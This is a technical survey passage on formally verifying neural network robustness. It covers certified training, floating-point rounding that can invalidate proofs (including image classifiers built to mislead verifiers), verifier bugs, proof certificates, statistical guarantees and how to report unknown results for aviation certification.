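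SortNet's lead at 8/255 comes from a different architecture, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the inputs change. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this magnitude. If so, better loss functions will not enable them to match SortNet.

An evaluator with only an approximate verifier may rank the training methods differently. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN. In the table, the unresolved share is accuracy under attack minus the proof rate.

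| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Proved by CROWN | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.4% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 4.3% |
| SABR | 79.7% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 17.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 68.8% | 50.1% | 18.7% |

Interval training gives the most proofs and the fewest unresolved points here, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 12 points. SABR and MTL-IBP need branch and bound to reach proof rates of about 63%. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that take little compute to verify instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

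### Training neurons to behave consistently

Liu and colleagues improve provability without computing any bounds during training. They encourage each ReLU to stay active, or stay inactive, throughout the perturbation set, which should leave fewer undecided neurons. Their loss is

ordinary loss − λ × (lowest consistency found in the perturbation set)

where λ controls how much consistency counts. An attack looks for the perturbed input with the lowest consistency.

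Liu and colleagues use cosine similarity in training because counting the neurons that keep their state would give no useful gradient. For each hidden layer, they compare the direction of the vector of incoming values before and after the perturbation. They also require the network's outputs before and after to be similar. Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute for the count. If a layer's incoming values change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the second neuron switches off, but the similarity is 0.9998.

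The gains are largest on networks that are otherwise hard to verify. On the large MNIST network at ε = 0.2, consistency training gave a proof rate of 46.3% and an ordinary accuracy of 99.0%, compared with 2.3% and 99.1% for TRADES. At ε = 0.3, consistency training left 52.5% of the neurons decided, compared with 0.1% for TRADES, but the verifier still proved nothing within 120 seconds.

The tradeoff was worse on CIFAR-10. The smallest network, trained for ε = 8/255, had an ordinary accuracy of 51.8%, against 59.2% with TRADES. Its proof rate was higher at 8/255 (7.5% against 1.0%) but lower at 2/255 (42.0% against 46.5%), so TRADES was better on both accuracy and proof rate for small disturbances.

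Increasing λ raises the proof rate only up to a point. In a test on 50 images at 2/255, raising λ from 0 to 3 increased the proof rate from 0% to 34% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 76% to 70%. Raising it to 9 reduced accuracy by another four points and produced no more proofs, although it halved the average verification time.

Liu and colleagues also report better results than SABR, but their SABR network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 has an ordinary accuracy of only 89.3%. Melis and colleagues list 99.1% for SABR at the same ε on a larger network. The comparison may therefore reflect poor tuning or an unsuitable architecture for SABR.

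### True stability or easier proofs

Training a network on a verifier's bounds may help the verifier more than the user. One way to test this is to compare the network with its teacher, which was trained to withstand attacks but not to be verifiable. De Palma reports the following figures, with the teacher first and the CC-Dist network second. The proof rates can exceed the accuracy under attack because they come from the first 500 test images rather than the full test set.

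| Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Proof rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% / 81.6% | 73.3% / 70.7% | 1.2% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% / 55.1% | 41.6% / 36.8% | 0.0% / 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% / 43.8% | 34.2% / 32.3% | 17.4% / 32.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.3% / 28.2% | 25.3% / 17.9% | 0.0% / 5.6% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the CC-Dist network's proof rate is 63 points higher than the teacher's, while its accuracy under attack is slightly lower. The teacher would be less stable than the 64.4% proved for the CC-Dist network only if the attack overestimated the teacher's stability by about 9 points. Proofs show that the attack overestimates the CC-Dist network's stability by at most about 6 points, so the two networks are probably about equally stable, and nearly all of the gain is in provability. At 8/255, the teacher is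 probably more stable.

The consistency-trained MNIST network shows the same pattern. Its proof rate is 44 points higher than the TRADES network's, but their accuracy under attack is almost identical, at 96.0% and 96.1%.

The objection is weaker when the alternative is an ordinarily trained network. With ordinary training, Liu and colleagues' smallest CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 77.6%, which fell to 10.0% under attack at 2/255. When the network was given consistency training instead, the verifier proved 46.0% of images stable. True stability therefore rose by at least about 36 points, though this estimate is imprecise because the proof rate comes from only 200 images. Accuracy without an attack fell to 69.0%.

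On the largest CIFAR-10 network tested, a weaker version of consistency training reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.9 points. Accuracy under attack rose from 10% to 61%, but an evaluator who looked only at the proof rate, which rose from 0% to 1%, would have missed most of this improvement.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified training loses little accuracy. Melis and colleagues proved 94.0% of images stable on the AD-CERT network, slightly more than the 93.8% that its teacher classified correctly under attack. The AD-CERT network is therefore at least as stable as its teacher, and its ordinary accuracy is only 0.6 points lower.

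On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the choice is much harder. The CC-Dist network misclassifies 45% of unperturbed images, compared with 22% for its teacher. If worst-case perturbations will be rare, a user may be better off with the teacher, even though a verifier can prove almost nothing about it. If the application requires a proof, the teacher is of little use, and engineers may have to look for a smaller perturbation set that still covers the real disturbances.

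## Checking that a proof holds for the deployed network

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function with exact weights and sums. The deployed network computes with rounded numbers, and its results can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once. A property proved for the function can therefore fail for the deployed network. The verifier may also contain bugs.

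### How the order of addition changes a result

Most networks compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

In the 32-bit format that many networks use, whole numbers run into this problem at 2^24, or 16,777,216. Adding 1 to that number gives the same number back, so

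16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

The 64-bit format gives 1 in both cases, because it doesn't reach the same problem until 2^53.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and a GPU splits such sums among many parallel threads. The order of addition then depends on the hardware, the library and the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together). On some systems, the order also varies from run to run.

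Careful verifiers use outward rounding, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This keeps the exact answer inside the bounds, but the answer that a deployed network computes can still fall outside them. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves this with a sum like 1 + 1 + 16,777,216. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 16,777,218 without rounding, so both of its bounds equal that number. A 32-bit network that starts with the large number gets 16,777,216, which is outside the bounds.

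### Networks built to mislead verifiers

The same study used this gap to build an attack. The researchers took a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and added a "detector" neuron, which computes a constant sum whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition. When the result shows that the network is running in the targeted environment, extra neurons shift the label scores by one place, and accuracy falls to 0.11%.

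They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images with ε = 0.1. In the table, ω is the first whole number at which adding 1 has no effect, such as 16,777,216 in 32-bit arithmetic. Each environment combines one of two libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and a batch size of 1 or 10.

| Backdoor | Sum in the detector | Left to right | Another order or precision | Environments that trigger it | Configurations with false proofs |
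|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 0 | 1 in a higher precision | one of two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | four ω/4, then 1, then four −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 0 | up to 15 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then ω − ω | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The configurations that failed typically reported 94 to 97 of the 100 images as robust, the same as for the original network. They included MIPVerify, DeepPoly, DeepZ and the β-CROWN code behind α-β-CROWN. DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two exact methods built on them detected Order2, but the researchers attribute this to luck because the methods don't guarantee it. For Order1, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 on one GPU setup raised the network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

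These networks are a worst case. The attacker has to control the weights, and the researchers concede that weights this large are easy to spot. None of the eight environments triggered Order3, so its false proofs apply to an order of addition that the network might never use. The study doesn't measure how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary network.

The study identifies one remedy, which is for the verifier to match the deployed network's exact precision, rounding rule and order of addition. This works only if the order is fixed and known. The study also mentions fixed-point arithmetic, where a verifier can account for a bounded rounding error.

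### The size of the correction for rounding

Another remedy is to bound the rounding error for every possible order at once. If a neuron adds n products, the error is at most about

n × u × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

where u is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic and the numbers stay within the format's normal range. With 784 products whose absolute values total 10, the limit is about 0.0005. In 64-bit arithmetic it is below 10^−12, while in 16-bit arithmetic it is almost 4, which would swamp most outputs. For the Order3 detector in 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 1,028 either side of 512. That range includes 0, so a verifier that used this limit would have to allow for the backdoor.

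Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds such limits into a fast approximate method. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a margin can change per unit of distance between two inputs. The ordinary check proves robustness if

margin at the original input > L × ε

If the margin is 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so it stays positive and the property holds. Here ε limits the straight-line distance between the two inputs, not the largest change to any one number.

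Murray first looked for false proofs from an existing certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has been proved correct. On three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, he found them only at magnitudes between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, and an attack found none at the usual magnitudes. He then added a constant of a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy barely changed, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images at ε = 0.3, but the attack found counterexamples for 24 of them. On a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, the attack refuted 370 proofs, or 7.9%.

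So rounding probably matters little for most proofs about ordinary 32-bit networks, but the exact-arithmetic check can't tell which networks are ordinary. Murray's corrected check is

margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input in the neighbourhood. L applies only to the exact network, so the proof needs both bounds to convert between rounded and exact values at the original input and at the nearby one. The method computes the bounds layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of its values.

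The correction reduces the share of test inputs proved robust by widely varying amounts. The table gives this share for each check. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured values to tighten the correction, which remains sound.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit correction | 32-bit correction with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
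| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

On the 62-character task, the correction averaged 8% of L × ε. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 109%, so it more than doubled the margin needed for a proof. The two networks have the same architecture, but the photographs are much larger in magnitude relative to ε, and rounding error grows with the size of the values being computed. With the correction, all the proofs still held in 64-bit arithmetic, but none did in 16-bit arithmetic.

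Bound propagation can lose far more proofs. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding. On CIFAR-10, the share of images both proved robust and correctly classified was 41.3% with exact arithmetic. It fell to 3.0% in a version that counted only part of the 32-bit rounding, and to 0.02% in GPUPoly's standard 32-bit mode. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance for each product, and these allowances build up through wide and deep networks. The comparison may favour Murray's method, because all the networks were trained to suit Lipschitz checks. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who turns on full rounding protection can't count on keeping most of the proofs.

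### Bugs in verifiers

When only one verifier reports a proof, the proof may still be wrong even if no attack finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou, the verifier from the runway-classifier study, reported proofs for an entire set of transformer problems. No other entrant could find a counterexample, and the organisers only later traced the result to a problem with an external solver.

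*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to catch such errors by planting counterexamples. The team trained 26 small networks with a two-part loss. One part pushed chosen inputs towards the wrong label by a tiny margin, and the other, adversarial training, removed counterexamples that an attack could find easily. The team then attacked each network with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that every attack missed. They also included ordinary problems, so that a developer couldn't assume every property was false.

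The planted inputs are hard to find because they lie in tiny regions. On two of the networks, in neighbourhoods with ε of 0.2 and 0.5, changing each number in a planted input by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the correct label.

Three established verifiers reported false proofs of properties with planted counterexamples. On two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with its mean, α-β-CROWN "proved" all ten such properties when it split neurons and seven when it split inputs. NeuralSAT "proved" all ten when it split neurons and four when it split inputs. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 such properties on a tanh network and two transformers. None of the tools gave a false proof on plain convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks.

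The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, the library that both α-β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. It treated every pooling window as moving by its own width, and it gave no warning when a network's window moved by a different amount. The developers have fixed the bug. An evaluator who had used one tool to confirm the other's answer would have got two matching false proofs, so a second verifier is a much better check if it doesn't share the first one's library.

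A tool may also answer "proved" without having a sound proof. Ladner and colleagues list 204 "proved" answers from SobolBox in the 2026 competition. SobolBox estimates output ranges by sampling and optimisation, and these answers are high-confidence but unsound, according to its own description. The competition penalises them only when another tool produces a counterexample.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

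Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. A proof certificate makes a "proved" answer checkable too, by recording enough of the argument for a small separate program to confirm it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that verifying a mature verifier would be close to infeasible, so checking each of its results is more practical.

For linear constraints, the certificate is a list of multipliers. Take the four-input network again, where the output f may not exceed 1.1. In the case where the sum s lies between 0 and 1, f equals s. A violation would have to satisfy all three of these constraints:

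f − s ≤ 0

s ≤ 1

−f ≤ −1.1

Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible, so this case contains no violation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the three conditions a checker has to test: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the right-hand sides add up to less than zero. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that the check involves no rounding.

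A branch-and-bound proof needs a certificate for every closed case and a check that the cases cover the whole problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of cases, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues removed unnecessary facts from proofs, which cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88% but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

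The checker has to be trustworthy as well. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so rounding could affect it too. Researchers have since built a checker that is itself proved correct. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker, and reports valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. It also notes that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

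A certificate protects against bugs in the verifier, but it normally applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. It doesn't show that rounding in the deployed network is harmless, or that the verifier received the right file.

### Checks before relying on a proof

An evaluator can guard against most of these problems with five checks:

1. Compare the exported network with the deployed one. Run the same inputs through both, using the target processor, precision, library version and batch size, and record the largest difference in each output. Small settings matter. Murray avoided running his models in TensorFlow, for example, because its 32-bit mode replaces the very smallest numbers with zero.
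2. Find out how the verifier handles its own rounding. MIPVerify rounds its interval bounds outward, and DeepPoly and DeepZ add error terms. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, the α-β-CROWN code it tested ignores rounding in its bound calculations.
3. Test the verifier on planted counterexamples in networks with the same kinds of layers and settings as the deployed one.
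4. Require a safety margin on the computed bound.
5. Re-run every counterexample on the target system. If it doesn't break the limit there, it hasn't shown a fault in the deployed network.

Borderline counterexamples need a fixed rule. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers recomputed its output in one fixed software version. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Allowing a tolerance on inputs would have enlarged the perturbation set, so a proof and a counterexample could both have counted as correct.

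### How a safety margin turns proofs into unknowns

A safety margin tightens the limit the verifier has to prove. Suppose rounding can move any output of the four-input network by up to 0.03. The property compares two outputs, one before and one after the perturbation, so rounding can change the deviation by up to 0.06. To guarantee a deviation of at most 0.6 in the deployed network, the verifier has to prove a limit of 0.54 for the exact network.

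With two inputs perturbed, α-CROWN's bound is 0.50, so the proof still holds. With three, the bound is 0.542, which exceeds the limit once the margin is subtracted, so the answer changes from proved to unknown. The network's true deviation is 0.50 in both cases, so the deployed network would meet the original limit either way.

Failing to prove the tighter limit doesn't show that the network violates the original one. If an attack finds an input with a deviation of 0.57, that input disproves the tighter limit of 0.54 but is within the original limit. A better verifier can't then prove the tighter limit. To prove the original limit, the evaluator would need a smaller rounding allowance, for example from 64-bit arithmetic, or a direct analysis of the deployed calculation.

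An evaluator can base the margin on the largest difference measured in the first check, but that difference comes from a sample, so the margin could be too small. Only a bound like Murray's guarantees that the margin is large enough. An evaluator who sets the margin to a multiple of the measured difference should describe it as an estimate.

Saving the computed bounds along with the answers also helps. After one run of CROWN, the evaluator can use them to count how many proofs would hold with any given margin, without running it again. This doesn't work as well for branch and bound, which usually stops as soon as its bound passes the limit. A proof that ends with almost no slack may have reached a much larger margin if the search had continued, so the evaluator should include the margin in the property before the run.

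## Reporting the results and deciding what they support

After checking the proofs, an evaluator has to turn the counts of proved, violated and unknown points into a statement about the network. In an invented example with 1,000 randomly drawn test points, the verifier proves the property at 620, an attack finds counterexamples at 180, and the other 200 stay unknown.

### A range instead of a single rate

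With N test points, P of them proved and U unknown, the range used in the magnitude sweeps becomes

P/N ≤ stable share ≤ (P + U)/N

In the invented case the range is 62% to 82%. Timeouts count towards U.

This range describes only the 1,000 tested points. To extend it to other inputs from the same source, the evaluator has to allow for sampling error. The standard error of a share p measured on N random points is √(p(1 − p)/N), and 1.96 standard errors either side gives 95% limits. The margin is 3.0 percentage points at the lower end and 2.4 at the upper end, so the range widens to about 59% to 84%. Testing more points would shrink only these margins. With 100,000 points in the same proportions, the range would still be about 62% to 82%, because the unknown answers account for the 20 percentage points between those limits.

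The standard error formula assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to 100 consecutive time steps from one battery. It also fails when every point gives the same answer. If the verifier proves all of 100 random points, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but about 3% of inputs could still lack a proof, since 100 random points would then all be proved about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

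Dropping the unknown points and reporting 620 out of 800, or 77.5%, assumes that unknown points are stable as often as settled ones, and there is no reason to expect that. On Airbus's stress-prediction networks, every point that remained after both the attack and CROWN turned out to be stable. If the same were true here, the right figure would be 82%. Dropping unknowns also means that a weaker attack produces a higher reported rate. If the attack found only 20 of the 180 counterexamples, the rate for the same network would rise to 620 out of 640, or 97%.

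Counting the unknown points as failures is also wrong. The evaluator has no proof of stability for 38% of the points, but has found failures at only 18%. Engineers who read "38% unstable" might retrain the network when they needed only a better verifier.

### Partial credit for overlapping ranges

Pal and colleagues report a second score alongside the proof rate for their battery and turbine networks. For each point, it is

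overlap = (width of the computed range that lies inside the permitted range) / (width of the computed range)

and the network's score is the average over all points. With 2.5% noise on all five battery features, the proof rate was 0% but the overlap score was 74%. They recommend the overlap score for applications that allow some flexibility and the proof rate for those that need a conservative approach.

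That advice is hard to defend, because the score can't separate stable points from unstable ones. In the earlier bearing example, a stable network and an unstable one both had a computed range of 870 to 1,130 hours, and the result for both was unknown. With 900 to 1,100 hours permitted, both networks score 200/260, or 77%. The 77% is also not a probability, because the outputs may not be spread evenly over the computed range, and the network may never reach much of it.

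The score mostly measures the width of the computed range. Once that range extends past the permitted range on both sides, doubling its width halves the score. When the battery noise doubled from 2.5% to 5%, the score fell from 74% to 36%, about what this effect alone would produce.

A score of zero means that the computed range lies wholly outside the permitted range. Every input in the neighbourhood then breaks the limit, so the point is violated and no attack is needed to show it. On the turbine network with noise on a single reading, the proof rate and the overlap score were both 13%. The two can be equal only if the other 87 points scored zero, which confirms that those failures come from inaccurate predictions rather than from noise.

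For an unknown point on a regression network, it is more useful to report how far the computed range exceeds the limit, which is 30 hours in the bearing example.

### Variation between training seeds

Le and Cao found a spread of up to 28.9 points between training seeds on digit classifiers. They compared the spread between seeds with the gains reported in 11 papers on provable robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. They conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing.

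The comparison is uneven because Le and Cao's own networks had ordinary training, and their digit classifiers were tested where the proof rate falls steeply. For networks trained to be provable, Kaulen and colleagues put seed noise at about half a point. The evidence from the Mars frost classifiers is also weaker than it looks. Their spread of 11.8 points was significantly larger than the second-largest published gain, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than the largest, 9.85 points (p = 0.17). That spread occurred at only one of six magnitudes. At the other five it was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, below both gains. Le and Cao count only proofs, so their results don't show whether the seed changes a network's stability or only how easy it is to prove.

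The advice to report uncertainty is still sound. Variation between seeds does not weaken the proofs for a finished network, because each proof applies to one set of weights, but it matters when engineers train ten networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test data. To check whether seeds that do well on some images also do well on others, they split their 100 test images into halves and compared the number of proofs each network had in each half. The correlation was at least 0.97 at every magnitude for the digit classifiers, but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 for the Mars classifiers.

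The Mars networks differed less to begin with. Their spread of six percentage points is six images in 100, so a few hard images in one half can change the ranking. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the network on one set of inputs and reporting the proof rate on another.

### What to do about an unknown answer

An unknown answer leaves the evaluator with several options, and each has a price.

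| Response | Possible gain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | a proof or counterexample for the original property | time, with no certainty of an answer |
| Smaller perturbation set | a proof for smaller or fewer disturbances | cover for the disturbances left out |
| Restricted operating domain | proofs throughout the conditions that remain | use of the system in other conditions |
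| Runtime check | a fallback whenever a reading has no proof | availability, plus another component to assure |
| Statistical guarantee | a limit on how often random disturbances cause failures | the worst case |
| New design | more points that the verifier can prove | the existing proofs, and often some accuracy |

The evaluator can narrow the range by running an exact method on a random sample of the unknown points. In the invented case, suppose the evaluator samples 50 of the 200 unknowns, and the method finishes on all 50 and finds 40 stable. The best estimate is then that 160 of the 200 are stable. That brings the stable share to an estimated 78% of all tested points, with 95% limits of about 76% and 80%. Before sampling, the range was 20 percentage points wide. If the method times out on some of the 50, the evaluator has to count those as unknown in the estimate, because they are unlikely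 to be typical.

A smaller perturbation set is legitimate if it still covers the real disturbance. If the requirement allowed for a 5% error and the sensor's data sheet gives 2%, a proof at 2% is enough. If the sensor can be off by 5%, a proof at 4% leaves errors between 4% and 5% unverified. An evaluator who keeps lowering ε until the proof rate looks good should also report the original result.

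Restricting the operating domain works only if the system can detect the boundary in service. A restriction to speeds "below 250 knots" is usable, unlike a restriction to inputs "away from the 200 points where the proof failed". If the unknown points are scattered throughout the domain, restricting the domain won't remove them.

A runtime check has to use the noisy reading, since the true value isn't available in service. If the sensor's error is at most ε, though, the true value lies in the box around the reading, so a proof for that box shows that the output for the true value is within tolerance of the output the system has just produced. Interval bounds take little enough computation that a system can calculate them for every reading and switch to a fallback when they fail to prove stability. For Airbus's network, the fallback could be the original simulation. But with the invented figures,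 and a check as precise as the evaluator's verifier, 38% of readings would trigger the switch, including some where the network was stable.

A new design could involve training the network to be easier to verify, making it smaller or giving it fewer inputs. Any such change means the evaluator has to repeat the verification, because none of the old proofs apply to the new weights.

### Guarantees for random disturbances

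Some networks are too large for any of these proofs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, studied segmentation networks, which give every pixel in an image its own label. On three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, both α-β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory. The team used conformal inference instead, a method that turns a random sample into a guarantee. In its basic form it works as follows:

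1. Choose a probability distribution over the perturbation set.
2. Draw a set of perturbed images, run the network on them, and record the average and the spread of each output.
3. Draw 8,000 more. For each one, find the output that deviates most from its average, relative to its spread, and record that deviation.
4. Sort the 8,000 deviations and take the second largest as the threshold. This gives every output an interval around its average.
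5. Call a pixel robust if the interval for its original label lies entirely above the intervals for all other labels.

With 99.7% confidence, a new perturbed image from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of falling inside all the intervals. Of the 8,000 deviations, eight would be expected to come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, and the threshold is too low only if at most one did. The chance of that is about e^(−8) × (1 + 8), or 0.3%.

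Step 3 keeps only the largest deviation in each image, so one guarantee covers all the pixels together. The network for street scenes has 8.3 million outputs. If the evaluator guaranteed each output separately at 99.9% and added up the chances of failure, the total would exceed 100%, which gives no guarantee for all the outputs together.

The basic intervals can be very loose when there are so many outputs. To tighten them, the team approximates each output by the nearest point in the convex region spanned by earlier samples, and applies the steps above only to the approximation error. When they checked one street image with a million further samples, about three fell outside the bounds, compared with the 1,000 allowed under the guarantee. The sampled outputs spanned 53% of the computed width, so the bounds are still somewhat conservative. Verification took 6 to 18 minutes per image on average,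 depending on the network.

The paper uses "unknown" in two senses. It first defines an unknown pixel as one whose label changes under some perturbations but not others. Such a pixel is violated, because any perturbation that changes its label is a counterexample. But the algorithm marks a pixel unknown when its computed intervals overlap, which can happen even if no perturbation changes the label.

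Hashemi and colleagues also compared the basic conformal method with two based on randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input many times and takes the most frequent label. On street photographs, conformal inference left 0.06% to 0.08% of pixels unresolved, while the smoothing methods left between 5% and 39%. The paper acknowledges that the guarantees differ. Smoothing covers every perturbation within a given distance, but only for the smoothed network, whereas conformal inference covers random draws from a chosen distribution, here a uniform one. Conformal inference may leave fewer pixels unresolved partly because its guarantee is weaker.

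Like any method based on random draws, conformal inference suits independent sensor noise but not a shared drift or an attacker. The probability should also be converted into a failure rate in use. If a camera takes 30 images a second, each with fresh noise, a 99.9% guarantee allows a failure about every 33 seconds. These results should be in a separate column of the table from the proofs.

### Inputs between the test points

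Belkacem and colleagues rate formal methods as suitable for checking the stability of a trained model, but describe their scalability as "doable but locally". They add that these methods are often limited in what they can prove over the input space and most of the tools are still academic.

Proofs around test points establish little about the inputs between them. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, so each box covers a tenth of the range of each input. With five inputs, 1,000 boxes that don't overlap cover 1% of the input space. With 216 inputs, as in Airbus's network, they cover about 10^(−213) of it. Even a new input that lands inside a proved box isn't proved stable, because part of its own neighbourhood lies outside the box.

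The objection is correct for any individual input. But volume is a strict measure, since real loads and images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. If the test points are a random sample of what the system will meet, the range of 59% to 84% for the share of stable inputs also applies to new inputs, though it doesn't identify which ones are stable. Belkacem and colleagues think local properties still allow meaningful validation if evaluators define them well, and they recommend combining formal and statistical methods.

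For networks with few inputs, Collins Aerospace has a stronger reply, which is to divide the whole input space into small boxes and verify each one. Belkacem and colleagues also note that global verification is sometimes possible when there are few inputs. One way to prove stability everywhere is to widen each box by ε on every side. If the verifier proves that an output varies by at most T over the widened box, then every input in the original box is stable at magnitude ε with tolerance T, because its whole neighbourhood lies inside the widened box. Each proof therefore covers infinitely many local properties. A useful classifier can't pass in every box, since its label has to change somewhere, but the boxes that fail show the evaluator where those changes occur.

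The running time limits this to small problems. With 20 slices per input, two inputs give 400 boxes, five give 3.2 million, and ten give about 10^13. At 6.6 milliseconds per proof, the time used earlier for few-pixel queries, five inputs would take about six hours and ten more than 2,000 years.

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) combines local proofs with a search for larger proved regions. The algorithm checks for early signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. It classifies a recording of speed and friction as normal or as one of four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. Two networks, each with ten hidden ReLUs, handle anomalies C and D. On networks this small, the complete verifier Marabou settled every query, leaving no unknown answers.

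The evaluation still has a gap, because the disturbances affect the raw recording, while the networks receive histograms that a Python program computes from it. The team knew of no tool that could analyse this program formally, so they perturbed each recording ten times, computed the histograms, and verified the smallest box that contained them. As they acknowledge, this box can miss histograms that the disturbance could produce and include others that it could not. With random noise, an eleventh value for any one bar of the histogram has up to a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten. The box changed little after ten runs, so the misses may be small, but the proof applies only to histograms inside the box. Conformal inference could give the box a known coverage, but it would need many more runs.

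The team's way of reporting its results is worth copying. Changing the signal's amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected the classification, but many of the changes in classification were only in the level of urgency. When the team counted only changes between "anomaly" and "no anomaly", the results were better for every kind of disturbance. The remaining errors under amplitude changes were more often missed anomalies than false alarms, which a single proof rate would have hidden.

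To cover inputs between the recordings, Longuet and colleagues looked for simple conditions that guarantee a class. For example, they proved that the network reports the lowest urgency of anomaly C for every histogram that stays within the limits of the known examples and has a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83. About 11% of the known examples fall outside this region. They found similar conditions for the highest urgency of C and for its absence, but not for the middle level or for any level of D. They conclude that formal verification is mature enough for industrial use. Their results reasonably support this for networks with ten hidden neurons, but not for much larger ones.

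### Certification guidance in aviation

EASA's guidance on machine learning separates several objectives that an evaluator's results could serve. EASA (2024) presented them at its AI Days conference:

- LM-02 asks the applicant to set requirements for stability and robustness, including metrics and acceptable levels.
- LM-11 asks for an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm.
- LM-12 asks the applicant to verify the stability of the trained model and document the result.
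- LM-13 asks for the same for the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions.

Proofs of local stability fit LM-12 best. None of these objectives sets a minimum proof rate. Under LM-02 the applicant has to propose the acceptable level, and it makes sense to do so before running the verifier, along with a rule for counting unknown points. In the invented case, the tested sample meets a requirement of 60% stable points and fails one of 85%. Whether it meets a requirement of 75% remains undecided until more of the unknown points are resolved.

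Formal methods are less help with the other two model objectives. Belkacem and colleagues rate them as unsuitable for LM-11, because the training algorithm is probably too large to analyse. For the corner cases under LM-13, they suggest combining formal and statistical methods. A box around a clear image is a poor description of snow on a runway, because snow doesn't change each pixel independently by up to ε. EASA's conference slides also suggest using the fragile points to check labels, because a training example with an unusually small stable neighbourhood may be mislabelled.

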